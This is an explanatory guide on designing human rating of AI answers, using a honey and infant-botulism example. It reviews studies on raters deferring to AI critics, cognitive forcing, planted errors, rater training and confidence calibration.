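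Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of users' reactions to the comments were positive. These figures show that programmers found many comments useful, but they are closer to measuring whether people prefer the critiques than whether people reach correct verdicts. The report doesn't compare these programmers with a group working without the reviewer. It also concerns code review, not the rating of answers for training, so it is weak evidence about whether critics improve raters' verdicts.

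Its main lesson for design is to show people fewer and more reliable comments. Trębacz and colleagues found that programmers ignore a noisy reviewer, so they accepted that theirs would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They weigh a comment's expected benefit against its costs:

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F

A comment is worth showing if P exceeds (V + F) / (S + F), where P is the probability that the comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the effort of checking it, and F is the harm from a false alarm.

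Suppose checking a critique loses 1 point, a false alarm loses another 4, and a correct critique gains 6. A critique is then worth showing when it is at least 50% likely to be right. If a correct critique could prevent infant botulism and gains 96 points, the threshold falls to 5%. But a critic that showed everything above 5% could produce mostly false objections, and raters would probably stop reading them. This calculation treats each critique separately, so it omits the effect on raters' trust.

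For the honey answers, a designer could limit the critic to two or three objections per answer and rank them by the harm they describe, so that the claim about spores comes before any complaint about length. For each objection, the critic should quote the exact words at issue and give a source the rater can open. When a rater compares two answers, the critic should examine both under the same limit, since an answer that receives more criticism may look worse for that reason alone.

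In a trial of the critic, the designer should pair some of the sound answers with a false but plausible objection. For answer B, this could be "The answer is too strict, because pasteurised honey is safe from six months". If raters often accept such objections, the critic can lead them to change a correct verdict to a wrong one, even if it also helps them find more real flaws. The designer then needs to change how raters are shown the critique, for example by having them record their own verdict first.

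## Keeping raters from deferring to the AI assistant

Suppose the assistant objects to answer B by falsely claiming that pasteurised honey is safe for babies from six months. Many raters will accept the objection because checking it takes several minutes and the assistant's earlier objections have mostly been right.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people form a general opinion of how competent the AI is and act on that. They rarely weigh each suggestion by itself, because that takes effort. An explanation can raise their trust regardless of its content.

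Raters can also score well by deferring. If the assistant is right about 75% of answers, a rater who always accepts its verdict scores 75% without reading anything. The odds that a given verdict is right are 3 to 1, so overruling it improves the rater's score only if the reason for doubt occurs more than three times as often with wrong verdicts as with right ones. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the reason has to occur more than 19 times as often, and a vague suspicion rarely meets that standard. But a rater who always accepts the assistant's verdicts isn't checking them, so the designer gains nothing by paying for the rater's work.

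Raters who do look further may interpret what they find in the assistant's favour. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Confirmation Bias*, using a reanalysis of older data and two experiments. They work on scalable oversight, the study of how people can check AI systems that know more than they do.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found that people who could question a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. They suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the chatbot and asking it for specific information.

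When Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts, they found that longer conversations were associated with worse answers on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. If cross-examination exposed the chatbot's mistakes, longer conversations should have led to better answers. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Those who cleared the conversation and started again were also right less often. Bowman and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

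This fits a simple strategy of answering the questions one knows and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. In an invented example, people know the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guess the others, so they score 47.5%. A chatbot is right on 60% of the questions people know and 60% of those they don't. With this strategy, people and chatbot together score 72% (30% + 0.7 × 60%), well above either alone, although nobody has judged any of the chatbot's answers. If a later model knows everything these people know and is right on 90% of the questions, the combination also scores 90%, so the people add nothing.

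The transcripts cannot prove that participants used this strategy. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, even if cross-examination helps. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy likely contributed to the good results. In another part of the experiment, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time, and conversation length was unrelated to accuracy. Nobody could have known those answers beforehand, so any benefit there must have come from something else.

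### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. Each of 192 people used an open-ended chat with an AI to help answer four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or Lojban (an invented language). Half first read the AI's arguments for both options.

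The AI alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it scored significantly worse, at 69%, so they would have done better to accept its answers. People who had also read both arguments scored 73%, not significantly different from the AI's score. The published paper names the AI as GPT-3.5, but an earlier and longer version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), names it as GPT-4.

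For the main trial, the researchers recruited 106 British freelancers, who answered 48 questions from the same four fields over several weeks. Each question involved the following steps:

1. The participant stated how likely each option was, without help.
2. The screen showed a long answer from GPT-4. Participants knew that these answers were right most of the time, but not always.
3. About half of the participants also saw six questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check that answer.
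4. The participant gave a revised probability.
5. The participant researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI.
6. The participant gave a final probability.

GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, so someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%. Participants with the research guidance scored 73% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Together they spent roughly 1,700 hours on research, but neither group did better than accepting every answer. Scores varied so little between participants that the guidance is unlikely to have helped by more than about one percentage point on these questions.

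The research had some value. Participants began almost undecided, giving the correct option an average probability equivalent to about 54%, and ended much more confident in it. They moved towards GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong, though further when it was right. Even when the answer was wrong, their confidence in it kept rising during the 20 minutes of checking.

Participants' written summaries suggest that many deferred to GPT-4 because they looked for something that contradicted it, found nothing, and took this as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

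A search that finds no contradiction is strong evidence that the AI is right only if it would probably have found one had the AI been wrong. Suppose a rater is 75% sure that the AI is right, and their searches never contradict a correct answer. If such searches expose nine in ten wrong answers, finding no contradiction should raise the rater's confidence to 97%. If they expose only two in ten, it should raise it to 79%. The searches in this trial were probably not very good at exposing wrong answers. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions it wrote were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

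Recchia and colleagues draw narrow conclusions from these experiments, which tested two simple kinds of help on two-option questions with people who lacked expert knowledge. They note that confirmation bias may be weaker with better methods or expert judges. The main trial had only twelve wrong answers, all from a model that is now several generations old. All participants saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research, so the trial cannot show how much this order mattered.

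### Judging first, waiting or asking for advice

One remedy is to have raters record a verdict before they see any help. The rater of answer B would enter "sound", then read the objection and decide whether it justifies changing the verdict. This also gives the designer an unassisted verdict on every answer, so the designer can easily see how often raters switch to the assistant's view and whether they are right to switch.

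This is a form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they can see or accept an AI's advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and the deliberate ruling out of alternatives. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues compared three forms of it:

- **Judge first:** people made a choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
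- **Wait:** people saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image, then saw its suggestion.
- **On demand:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. In each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the meals it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient. Some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestions immediately, in some cases with a note when its confidence was low. The table shows the share of correct choices.

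| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Also chose the best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately almost never found the right ingredient. Cognitive forcing undid a little under half of this harm (19 of 41 percentage points), but it did not improve accuracy across all meals. The three forms did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to choose judging first over a delay or a button.

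On five-point scales, people rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64), though no more difficult to work with. They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but these differences were significant only among people high in need for cognition, meaning they enjoy demanding mental work. In that group, trust was 3.56 against 3.89 and liking was 3.44 against 3.75.

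Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing may widen the gap between people, because it helped those high in need for cognition, who enjoy hard thinking, more than others. The gap did widen in choosing the best replacement, where accuracy on the AI's mistakes rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group. On the easier task of finding the ingredient, both groups improved substantially, by 21 and 17 points respectively. Designers therefore have little reason to reserve forcing for raters who enjoy hard thinking.

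Each form has a weakness in rating work. A 30-second delay adds more than eight hours to every 1,000 answers, and an online rater can spend it looking at another window. With a button, raters who already trust the assistant will probably click every time. Judging first also takes longer and helps little if the rater has no basis for a verdict. In the trial by Recchia and colleagues, the freelancers all stated a probability before they saw GPT-4's answer and still deferred to it; a rater whose first estimate is 54% has almost no opinion to defend.

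### Showing the case for both sides

Raters who cannot form their own view might do better if they see an argument for each possible verdict. Recchia and colleagues report in the longer version of their paper that this raised accuracy in the preliminary experiment when the AI was wrong, but brought no overall advantage. In their fact-checking experiment, Si and colleagues found a similar trade-off between resisting wrong advice and accepting good advice.

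Raters should see the arguments before they know which side the assistant favours. According to Recchia and colleagues, a judge should ideally start out neutral and not know the AI's own view. For answer B, the screen could show two short arguments in random order, one that the ban on honey must include pasteurised honey and one that it need not, without the assistant's verdict.

A fuller version of this idea is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In some experiments, people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single AI adviser. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the adviser in those experiments argued for the correct answer only half the time. A judge who always agreed with it would have scored 50%, which left debate plenty of room to do better. In one of the experiments, by Khan and colleagues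 (2024), judges also agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made them less accurate.

An assistant on a rating screen would normally argue for the answer it considers correct, so agreeing with it is a much better strategy and harder for other methods to improve on. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with debate, or any other method of scalable oversight, than with a leading model that chose which answer to argue for. Debate's successes against weaker alternatives do not show that it works in these conditions, though it may.

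### Listing what the assistant takes for granted

Sometimes a wrong verdict depends on an assumption that the assistant has not stated. For example, the objection to answer B holds only if pasteurising makes honey safe for babies. A rater can look up this factual claim if it is written out separately.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt of this kind with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. For each task, participants saw the AI's plan and the draft based on it. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans and carried it through to the drafts. After giving a first opinion, each participant did one of four things:

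- continued without a prompt
- picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it
- picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed (the what-if prompt)
- completed the assumptions prompt and then the what-if prompt.

Participants then gave a second opinion and described any problems they had found. In the main results, people who identified assumptions overlooked fewer errors than people who answered the what-if prompt, but no group differed significantly from the people without a prompt, either in overlooking errors or in rejecting sound work. These results support a weaker claim than Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance most effectively, without increasing mental effort.

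In the appendix, Ghosh and colleagues adjust accuracy for differences between participants and tasks. This reverses the order of the four groups, which makes the result harder to interpret.

| Prompt | Rank for accuracy in the main results | Adjusted accuracy in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 (best) | 33% |
| Both | 2 | 42% |
| None | 3 | 52% |
| What-if | 4 | 58% |

The paper describes the two sets of results as consistent, but they are not. Its tables don't resolve the discrepancy, because they report only how well different statistical models fit the data. A likely explanation is that the adjusted figures count wrong judgements instead of right ones. This would also explain why plans with errors have the lower accuracy in the main results but the higher accuracy in the appendix. If so, adjusted accuracy would be 67% with the assumptions prompt and 48% without a prompt.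 Even then, the appendix reports the difference between these two groups as significant in one analysis (p = 0.002) but not in another (p = 0.33).

The prompt is still worth trying because it takes little effort to add. In separate interviews, it helped one participant, who had been unsure how to start checking a draft, notice that the AI seemed to assume it had information missing from the source. Adding the what-if prompt seems less worthwhile. People found the two prompts together more helpful than either alone, but using both did not make them measurably more accurate.

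Participants could choose from assumptions written by GPT-4o or enter their own. A rating screen should also let raters add assumptions, because a model that treats pasteurised honey as safe may not list that as an assumption.

### Planting errors in the assistant's output

Raters who never catch the assistant making a mistake have little reason to keep checking. Planting known errors in its output, like the false objection to answer B, may therefore keep them alert, and it also shows how often they defer.

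In a July 2026 study, Dong and colleagues planted errors in an AI assistant's scores to measure whether raters deferred to it. Twelve experts first scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5, without help. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. The researchers warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but did not tell them that some of its scores had been changed by at least two points.

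On the 26 usable planted errors, experts disagreed with the AI (gave an agreement rating of 1 or 2) 44% of the time, and they disagreed with 10% of its correct scores. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, so the experts could tell good scores from bad ones to some extent but were reluctant to object. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off. They noticed undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51% against 40%).

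The experts did much better at keeping the AI's errors out of their own scores. Where the AI's score was a planted error, they revised about a fifth of their ratings. Only 17% of those revisions moved towards the AI's score, or about 11 of all 312 ratings. Many experts who failed to object to a false score had already recorded a different one and kept it.

This is encouraging for having raters judge before they see the AI's scores, but the study had no group that saw the scores from the start, so it does not show that the blind round protected participants from deferring to the AI. The participants were also experienced teachers, with more relevant knowledge than the freelancers judging questions about surgery. The researchers did not compare experts who saw planted errors with experts who did not, so we cannot tell from this study whether such errors make people more careful. In the translation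 experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, raters kept fewer of the AI's marks just after it had missed an obvious mistake, which hints that planted errors could have this effect.

Planting too many errors can make raters trust the assistant less than it deserves. Suppose the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, and the designer replaces 100 of every 1,000 outputs with errors. Raters will then see about 145 wrong outputs per 1,000, nearly three times the natural rate. If they learn afterwards which outputs were wrong, they will reasonably underestimate the assistant's accuracy. The designer can limit this by planting fewer errors, telling raters that some mistakes are deliberate, and reporting the assistant's natural error rate separately. The designer should also exclude ratings made with a planted error on the screen from the data used to train a model.

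### When raters ignore good advice

Any measure that makes raters doubt the assistant can also make them reject correct advice. The research guidance in the main trial by Recchia and colleagues seems to have had this effect. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants moved towards its answer about equally with or without guidance. When it was right, those with guidance moved less. The guidance may have failed to help because participants spent their time on unhelpful questions or followed it mechanically. But the difference was small, and the guided group scored lower only among the first 67 participants, not the other 39.

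In the meal experiment, cognitive forcing probably also made people less accurate when the AI was right, by about five points. Buçinca and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for those meals, but their other figures imply the drop. Forcing raised accuracy at finding the ingredient by 19 points when the AI was wrong but by only one point over all meals, and the AI was right about three quarters of them.

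On these figures, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. When people must also choose the best replacement, the threshold is a little over two fifths. Both numbers are rough, because they come from rounded averages and assume that people respond the same way however often the AI fails. Still, they support Buçinca and colleagues' suggestion to use forcing only on the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A designer could require a first verdict on answers where the assistant's confidence is low or an error could do serious harm, and show the advice at once on the rest. As with routing by confidence, a random sample of the rest should get the same check.

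It can be hard to tell, even afterwards, whether an AI's advice was good, because the answer can depend on the reference scores. In the study by Dong and colleagues, the AI's original scores differed from the AI-influenced reference scores by an average of 0.55 points, compared with 0.73 for the assisted experts' scores, which suggests that the experts ignored useful advice. But the AI's scores differed from the experts' combined blind scores by 0.85 points, compared with 0.87 for the typical unassisted expert, so by that standard following the AI would have made the experts almost no more accurate.

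How much raters should defer to the assistant also depends on which of them knows more. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). Where the AI was better than people at a task, people working with it typically did worse than the AI alone. Where people were better, the combination did better than either. If raters know less than the assistant, giving them evidence or finding better-informed raters may therefore help more than making the existing raters more suspicious.

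The form should require the same work from raters whether they keep or change their first verdict, just as it should whether they accept or reject an answer. For example, when a rater's first verdict on answer B differs from the assistant's, the form can ask for the sentence from a source that settles whether a baby may have pasteurised honey, whichever verdict the rater then chooses.

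## Training raters and checking their confidence

Asking raters for a first verdict protects them from a mistaken assistant only if they have some basis for it. Training can provide that basis, but the term covers at least four activities with different effects.

| Activity | What the rater does | What it can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written guidelines | Reads what counts as a flaw and how serious each kind is | Conventions, such as whether a missing source lowers the score | Whether the rater notices the flaw |
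| Worked examples | Judges practice answers, then sees the right verdict and the reasons | What the rater expects and where the rater looks | Ignorance of subjects that the examples leave out |
| Norming | Scores the same answers as colleagues, then compares the results with agreed scores | How the rater applies the scale | A mistake in the agreed scores |
| Feedback on confidence | Says how sure each verdict is, then learns how often it was right | Overconfidence and underconfidence | How well the rater tells flawed answers from sound ones |

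### Guidelines and worked examples

To write guidelines, a designer lists the decisions raters will face and gives a borderline case for each. A few raters then apply the draft to the same answers, and the designer rewrites any rule they interpret differently. For the honey question, a rule could be that an answer containing dangerous advice fails, whatever its other merits. But a rater who believes that heat destroys the spores can follow this rule and still pass answer A, because they don't recognize its advice as dangerous.

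In worked examples, raters first judge an answer, then see the correct verdict and a short explanation. A rater who approved answer A would read that the baby's safety depends on the claim about spores, and that a quick search on infant botulism is enough to check it. The habit of looking for the claim that matters most may carry over to other questions, though the fact about honey is of little use there.

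Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested both methods on a related task. Crowdworkers read five short texts each and judged whether a person or GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had written them. Without training they were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers then gave new groups one of three short trainings:

- **Instructions:** people read that repetition and factual errors can reveal a machine, while grammar, spelling and style can mislead.
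- **Examples:** people judged three practice texts and saw the correct answer and an explanation after each.
- **Comparison:** people saw each practice text beside one with the same opening from the other source, guessed which was the machine's, and then saw the answer and explanation.

The table gives accuracy for each kind of text, with 130 people per group for each kind. The last column is the average share of verdicts that people marked "definitely" instead of "possibly".

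| Training | Stories | News | Recipes | All | "Definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 50% | 56% | 50% | 52% | 49% |
| Examples | 57% | 53% | 56% | 55% | 65% |
| Comparison | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% | 53% |

Only the examples raised overall accuracy significantly, and the effect was small (d = 0.25, a quarter of a standard deviation). They helped most with stories (8.6 points) and least with news (1.9 points), but the gain was not significant for any single type of text. Clark and colleagues suggest that the story examples may have corrected a belief that machines cannot write creatively.

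Part of the change was that people suspected a machine more often. Untrained people called about 36% of the machine texts machine-written, and roughly the same share of the human ones. After the examples, people called about 50% of the machine texts and 39% of the human ones machine-written. By these figures, which are calculated from the paper's averages, d′ (how well people told the two apart) rose slightly, from roughly 0 to 0.3, and c (their bias towards answering "human") fell from about 0.4 to 0.1.

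The examples also changed what people commented on. In samples of 150 comments, the share of remarks about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. Designers of rating procedures want this shift, but it raised accuracy by only about five points. Confidence grew more than accuracy, as the share of "definitely" verdicts rose by 14 points.

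The task differs from rating because a fluent machine-written story may contain no visible sign of its origin, whereas answer A contains a false sentence that anyone can look up. The trainings were also very short, because the researchers wanted to keep the task cheap. They had tried a more demanding training, in which people rewrote machine text to make it seem more human, but fewer than 30% of workers stayed with it.

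Later studies with newer AI systems are somewhat more encouraging. Practice on AI-generated images raised intelligence analysts' d′ by about as much as the examples did here, but barely changed how strict they were. Translation raters marked more errors after a detailed tutorial and clearer guidelines, although nobody checked how many of the extra marks were right.

### Teaching raters the standard

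Psychologists have studied rater training for longer in performance appraisal, where managers score employees. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) divides this training into four strategies. Rater error training warns raters about faults such as the halo effect and leniency. Performance dimension training familiarises them with the qualities on the rating form, and behavioural observation training teaches them to notice and record what employees do. Frame-of-reference training teaches a shared standard for each score.

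Error training has a poor record, although it is the obvious choice for a designer worried about shortcuts. In Borman's (1979) experiment, reported in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, it reduced the halo effect without improving accuracy. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, then had them rate people on video. Error training again reduced the halo effect without improving accuracy. Accuracy training did improve accuracy, but people who had both kinds rated less accurately than people who had accuracy training alone.

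For example, suppose a rater gives answer A a 5 on all five criteria before the course. The trainer explains that identical scores are a sign of the halo effect, so next time the rater gives it 5 for correctness, 4 for completeness, 5 for clarity, 3 for tone and 4 for structure. The scores now vary as the trainer wanted, but the rater still gives the answer full marks for correctness despite its false claim about spores.

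Measures of halo and leniency are poor substitutes for gold labels. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of ten studies with 1,096 participants, found an average correlation of only 0.05 between such measures and accuracy. Less halo after a course is therefore almost no evidence that raters are right more often.

Frame-of-reference training teaches people what a correct score looks like. A session for raters of AI answers could follow the usual steps:

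1. The trainer reads out the definition of each criterion and each point on its scale.
2. The trainer describes answers that deserve a low, middling and high score on each criterion.
3. Each rater scores a practice answer of mixed quality alone.
4. The group compares and discusses the scores.
5. The trainer gives the agreed score for each criterion and explains it.

In experiments, this training takes about 45 minutes. Answer A would be a good practice case because it deserves a 2 for correctness and a 5 for clarity. Raters who let one score influence the other will see the gap immediately. Norming sessions in rating projects are similar.

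The meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt supports frame-of-reference training, and so does *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), which covers more than four times as many studies. The benefit depends on how researchers measure accuracy. Borman's differential accuracy, which reflects whether a rater ranks people correctly on each quality, was among the measures that improved most. This improvement is useful when raters compare models. A designer who needs a correct pass or fail on every answer has more reason for caution, since raters can rank answers correctly and still score all of them too high.

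Much of the benefit of rater training may come from practice. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) notes that earlier studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easy to show an improvement. In the paper's own experiment, repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The content of the training raised agreement between raters but did not improve accuracy beyond the control group's. On this evidence, most of a 45-minute session should go to scoring answers and getting feedback on the scores, with only a few minutes for definitions.

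Even raters who know the subject well may gain little from training. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training did not significantly change how the assessment tools performed, though a trial this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

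### Differences that remain after norming

Attempts to make essay raters score alike have a long history. Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, had eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters score essays for a university English test before and after training. In this study and an earlier one, training made each rater's scoring more consistent, but some raters remained harsher than others. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* quotes Weigle's conclusion that training "cannot make raters into duplicates of each other".

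Consistency still helps, because software can correct a steady bias. If a rater's correctness scores average one point below the gold labels across a large test set, the software can add a point. Without the correction, this rater would give answer B a 4 for correctness instead of a 5, and a slightly clumsier but equally sound answer might score below the minimum of 4 and fail. This kind of correction can't help with a rater who is two points too harsh in the morning and two points too lenient in the afternoon, because the average bias is zero.

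Raters may also need less training than designers expect. Davis (2014) studied people scoring spoken answers in a language test. In the first session, before they had received any training or seen the rubric, their severity and consistency already met the usual standard for such tests. Davis suggests that the example responses provided in that session may explain this. A designer can check whether new raters need a longer course by first giving them a few scored examples and testing them.

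For some judgements, agreement remains moderate even after repeated norming. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) had two education experts score how well people resolved conflicts and managed a project in conversations with AI teammates. The experts used rubrics that the researchers had already tested on sample conversations and rewritten where agreement was low. After several rounds of norming, the experts' kappa was between 0.45 and 0.64. A kappa of 0.45 means that they achieved 45% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

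Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, report a similar result for business documents. Eight trained raters, working in pairs, reached an agreement of 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers suspect that the rubric was ambiguous. If two raters still read a criterion differently after several discussions, splitting or rewording it will probably help more than another session. Where the quality itself is a matter of opinion, keeping both scores is better than pressing the raters to agree.

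### When a team agrees on the wrong score

Norming can teach raters the session leader's mistakes. Suppose the leader wrongly believes that pasteurised honey is safe and has set the agreed score for answer A's correctness at 5. The one rater who noticed the error and gave the answer a 2 is told that this was too harsh. That rater then scores similar answers higher, which raises agreement but makes the scores less accurate.

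Norming can also remove the benefit of having several raters. If five raters are each right on 80% of answers and make independent mistakes, their majority is right on about 94%. Suppose norming raises each rater's accuracy to 82% but makes all five give the same verdict every time. Their majority is then right on only 82%, even though each rater has improved. Real raters fall between these extremes, but a designer who measures only individual accuracy and agreement would miss the loss.

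The study by Clark and colleagues shows how little agreement can reveal. The group with the highest agreement, people who had read the instructions and then judged stories, was right only 50% of the time. (Their agreement was still very low, at 0.11 on Krippendorff's alpha.)

Feedback on planted errors counters this because the correct verdict does not depend on the group's opinion. The designer changes a sound answer, keeps a source that proves the change wrong, and shows raters that source after they have judged. If the whole team passes "unless it is pasteurised" in answer B, the health agency's sentence overrules all of them, including the trainer. Several precautions make this more reliable:

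- Someone who will not lead the session chooses the errors and checks the sources.
- Raters submit their verdicts before any discussion, so that the designer can see which mistakes they shared from the start.
- The practice set includes sound answers, so that raters do not simply learn to flag everything.
- Anyone may challenge an agreed score by producing a better source.

Feedback after every item can make people miss more flaws when flaws are rare, as in the search experiments, so it belongs in practice sessions with plenty of flawed answers. In ordinary work, the designer can give raters their results on hidden test answers in batches.

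### Scoring confidence

Raters can learn to judge more accurately and to estimate how often they are right. The Brier score measures both skills together. For each verdict, the rater states the probability that it is correct, and the outcome counts as 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is not.

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. The formula uses the same squared difference as the payment rule described earlier. Suppose a rater judges 100 answers, claims to be 90% sure each time and is right about 70 of them. The score is (70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9²) / 100 = 0.25. If the same rater had said 70% each time, the score would be (70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7²) / 100 = 0.21.

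The score is lower only because the rater is better calibrated. The rater has made the same 30 mistakes, so if passing answer A was one of them, answer A still passes. The table adds another rater who is also right on 70 answers but can tell which verdicts are doubtful.

| Stated confidence | Correct verdicts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 100 answers | 70 | 0.25 |
| 70% on all 100 answers | 70 | 0.21 |
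| 90% on 50 answers, 50% on the other 50 | 45 + 25 = 70 | 0.17 |

A rater who claims 90% confidence but is right on 70% of verdicts gets a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a rater who expresses no opinion by saying 50% every time. The score combines calibration with the ability to separate sure verdicts from doubtful ones, so a designer should also look at the underlying counts.

Raters need to see those counts too. In a feedback session, they judge a batch of test answers and state their confidence before seeing any AI advice, because the advice could raise their confidence. The software then groups the verdicts by stated confidence and reports, for example, "When you said 90%, you were right 70% of the time." Raters then judge new answers and compare the results.

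Each group needs enough verdicts, because a small group can make a well-calibrated rater look overconfident. A rater who is right 90% of the time will still get 16 or fewer out of 20 correct about 13% of the time.

Weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but not about general knowledge, which suggests that regular feedback teaches a narrow skill. A rater who is well calibrated on medical answers may therefore need separate feedback on legal ones. Shorter courses have raised confidence in some cases and lowered it in others. The business students who had played the debiasing game became less sure of their decisions, while the examples in the experiment by Clark and colleagues made people much surer. A course can therefore improve verdicts while worsening calibration, which a designer who records only accuracy will not notice.

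Software can correct a rater's stable overconfidence without any training. If the rater's "90%" verdicts are right only 70% of the time on a large set of test answers, the software can replace 90% with 70%, which lowers the Brier score for those verdicts from 0.25 to 0.21. But if a rater says 90% about everything, nobody can tell from the ratings which verdicts are less reliable, and neither can the software. Training has to help the rater distinguish, for instance, "I know this" from "this sounds right".

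### Which answers need a second rater

Raters' confidence is most useful for deciding which answers should get a second opinion. Suppose an expert who is right on 90% of answers of any kind can review 50 of the 100, and the expert's verdict replaces the rater's. For the last rater in the table, the expert can review the 50 answers on which the rater was only 50% sure. The expert gets 45 of these right and the rater gets 45 of the others right, for a total of 90. For the rater who said 70% every time, the designer can only choose 50 answers at random, which gives 45 correct verdicts from the expert and 35 from the rater on average, for a total of 80. Both raters are well calibrated and get 70 answers right on their own, but the expert's review adds 20 correct verdicts for the first rater and only 10 for the second.

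The designer can also calculate a threshold. A second rating is worth paying for if

(second rater's accuracy − first rater's confidence) × cost of a wrong verdict > cost of the second rating

If the expert is right 90% of the time, a wrong verdict costs $20 and a review costs $2, the designer should send the expert every answer on which the first rater is less than 80% sure. Calibration matters directly here, because the overconfident rater who reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time never triggers a review. If that rater had reported 70%, every answer would have gone to the expert. For advice on infant botulism, where a wrong verdict costs far more than $20, the threshold rises to almost 90%, the expert's accuracy.

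This method fails when polished wording makes raters more confident as well as more likely to accept an answer. Suppose a rater reports 80% confidence in every verdict and is right on 95% of the plainly written answers and 65% of the polished ones. With equal numbers of each, the rater is right on 80% overall and appears perfectly calibrated, but is 15 percentage points too confident about polished answers like A. The designer should therefore check calibration separately for polished and plain answers, using the pairs that differ only in tone. A second rater should also check a random sample of confident verdicts, as with an AI's confident verdicts.

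### Refreshers

The debiasing games lost about a quarter of their initial effect within two to three months, which gives a first guess for how often to repeat the training. Farach and colleagues also cite evidence from meta-analyses that brief courses often change attitudes immediately, but that the change fades without reinforcement.

A refresher needs new practice answers because raters may remember the old ones. It can be short if it concentrates on what the raters have recently missed. For example, a team that still catches false dates but has begun to accept answers that lack warnings should practise on missing warnings. Rereading the guidelines would take less effort, but Clark and colleagues describe instructions as the easiest kind of training to ignore, and raters who have already read the guidelines have even less reason to read them closely.

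### Choosing raters instead of training them

A designer can also test applicants and keep the best. The usual filters on crowdwork sites are a weak form of selection, because a record of acceptable work on other tasks doesn't show that someone can do this one. Clark and colleagues accepted only workers with an approval rate above 95% and more than 1,000 completed tasks, and they excluded 18.6% of participants for poor explanations. Without training, the remaining participants still could not distinguish GPT-3's texts from human ones.

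A test made of real rating work is more informative, but a short one overstates the accuracy of the top scorers. Suppose applicants' true accuracy averages 75%, with a standard deviation of five points, and each applicant judges 40 test answers. The top-scoring quarter will average about 86% on the test, but much of their lead over the average is luck, and their accuracy on later work will be about 79%. With 200 test answers, the top quarter would average about 82% on the test and about 80% on later work.

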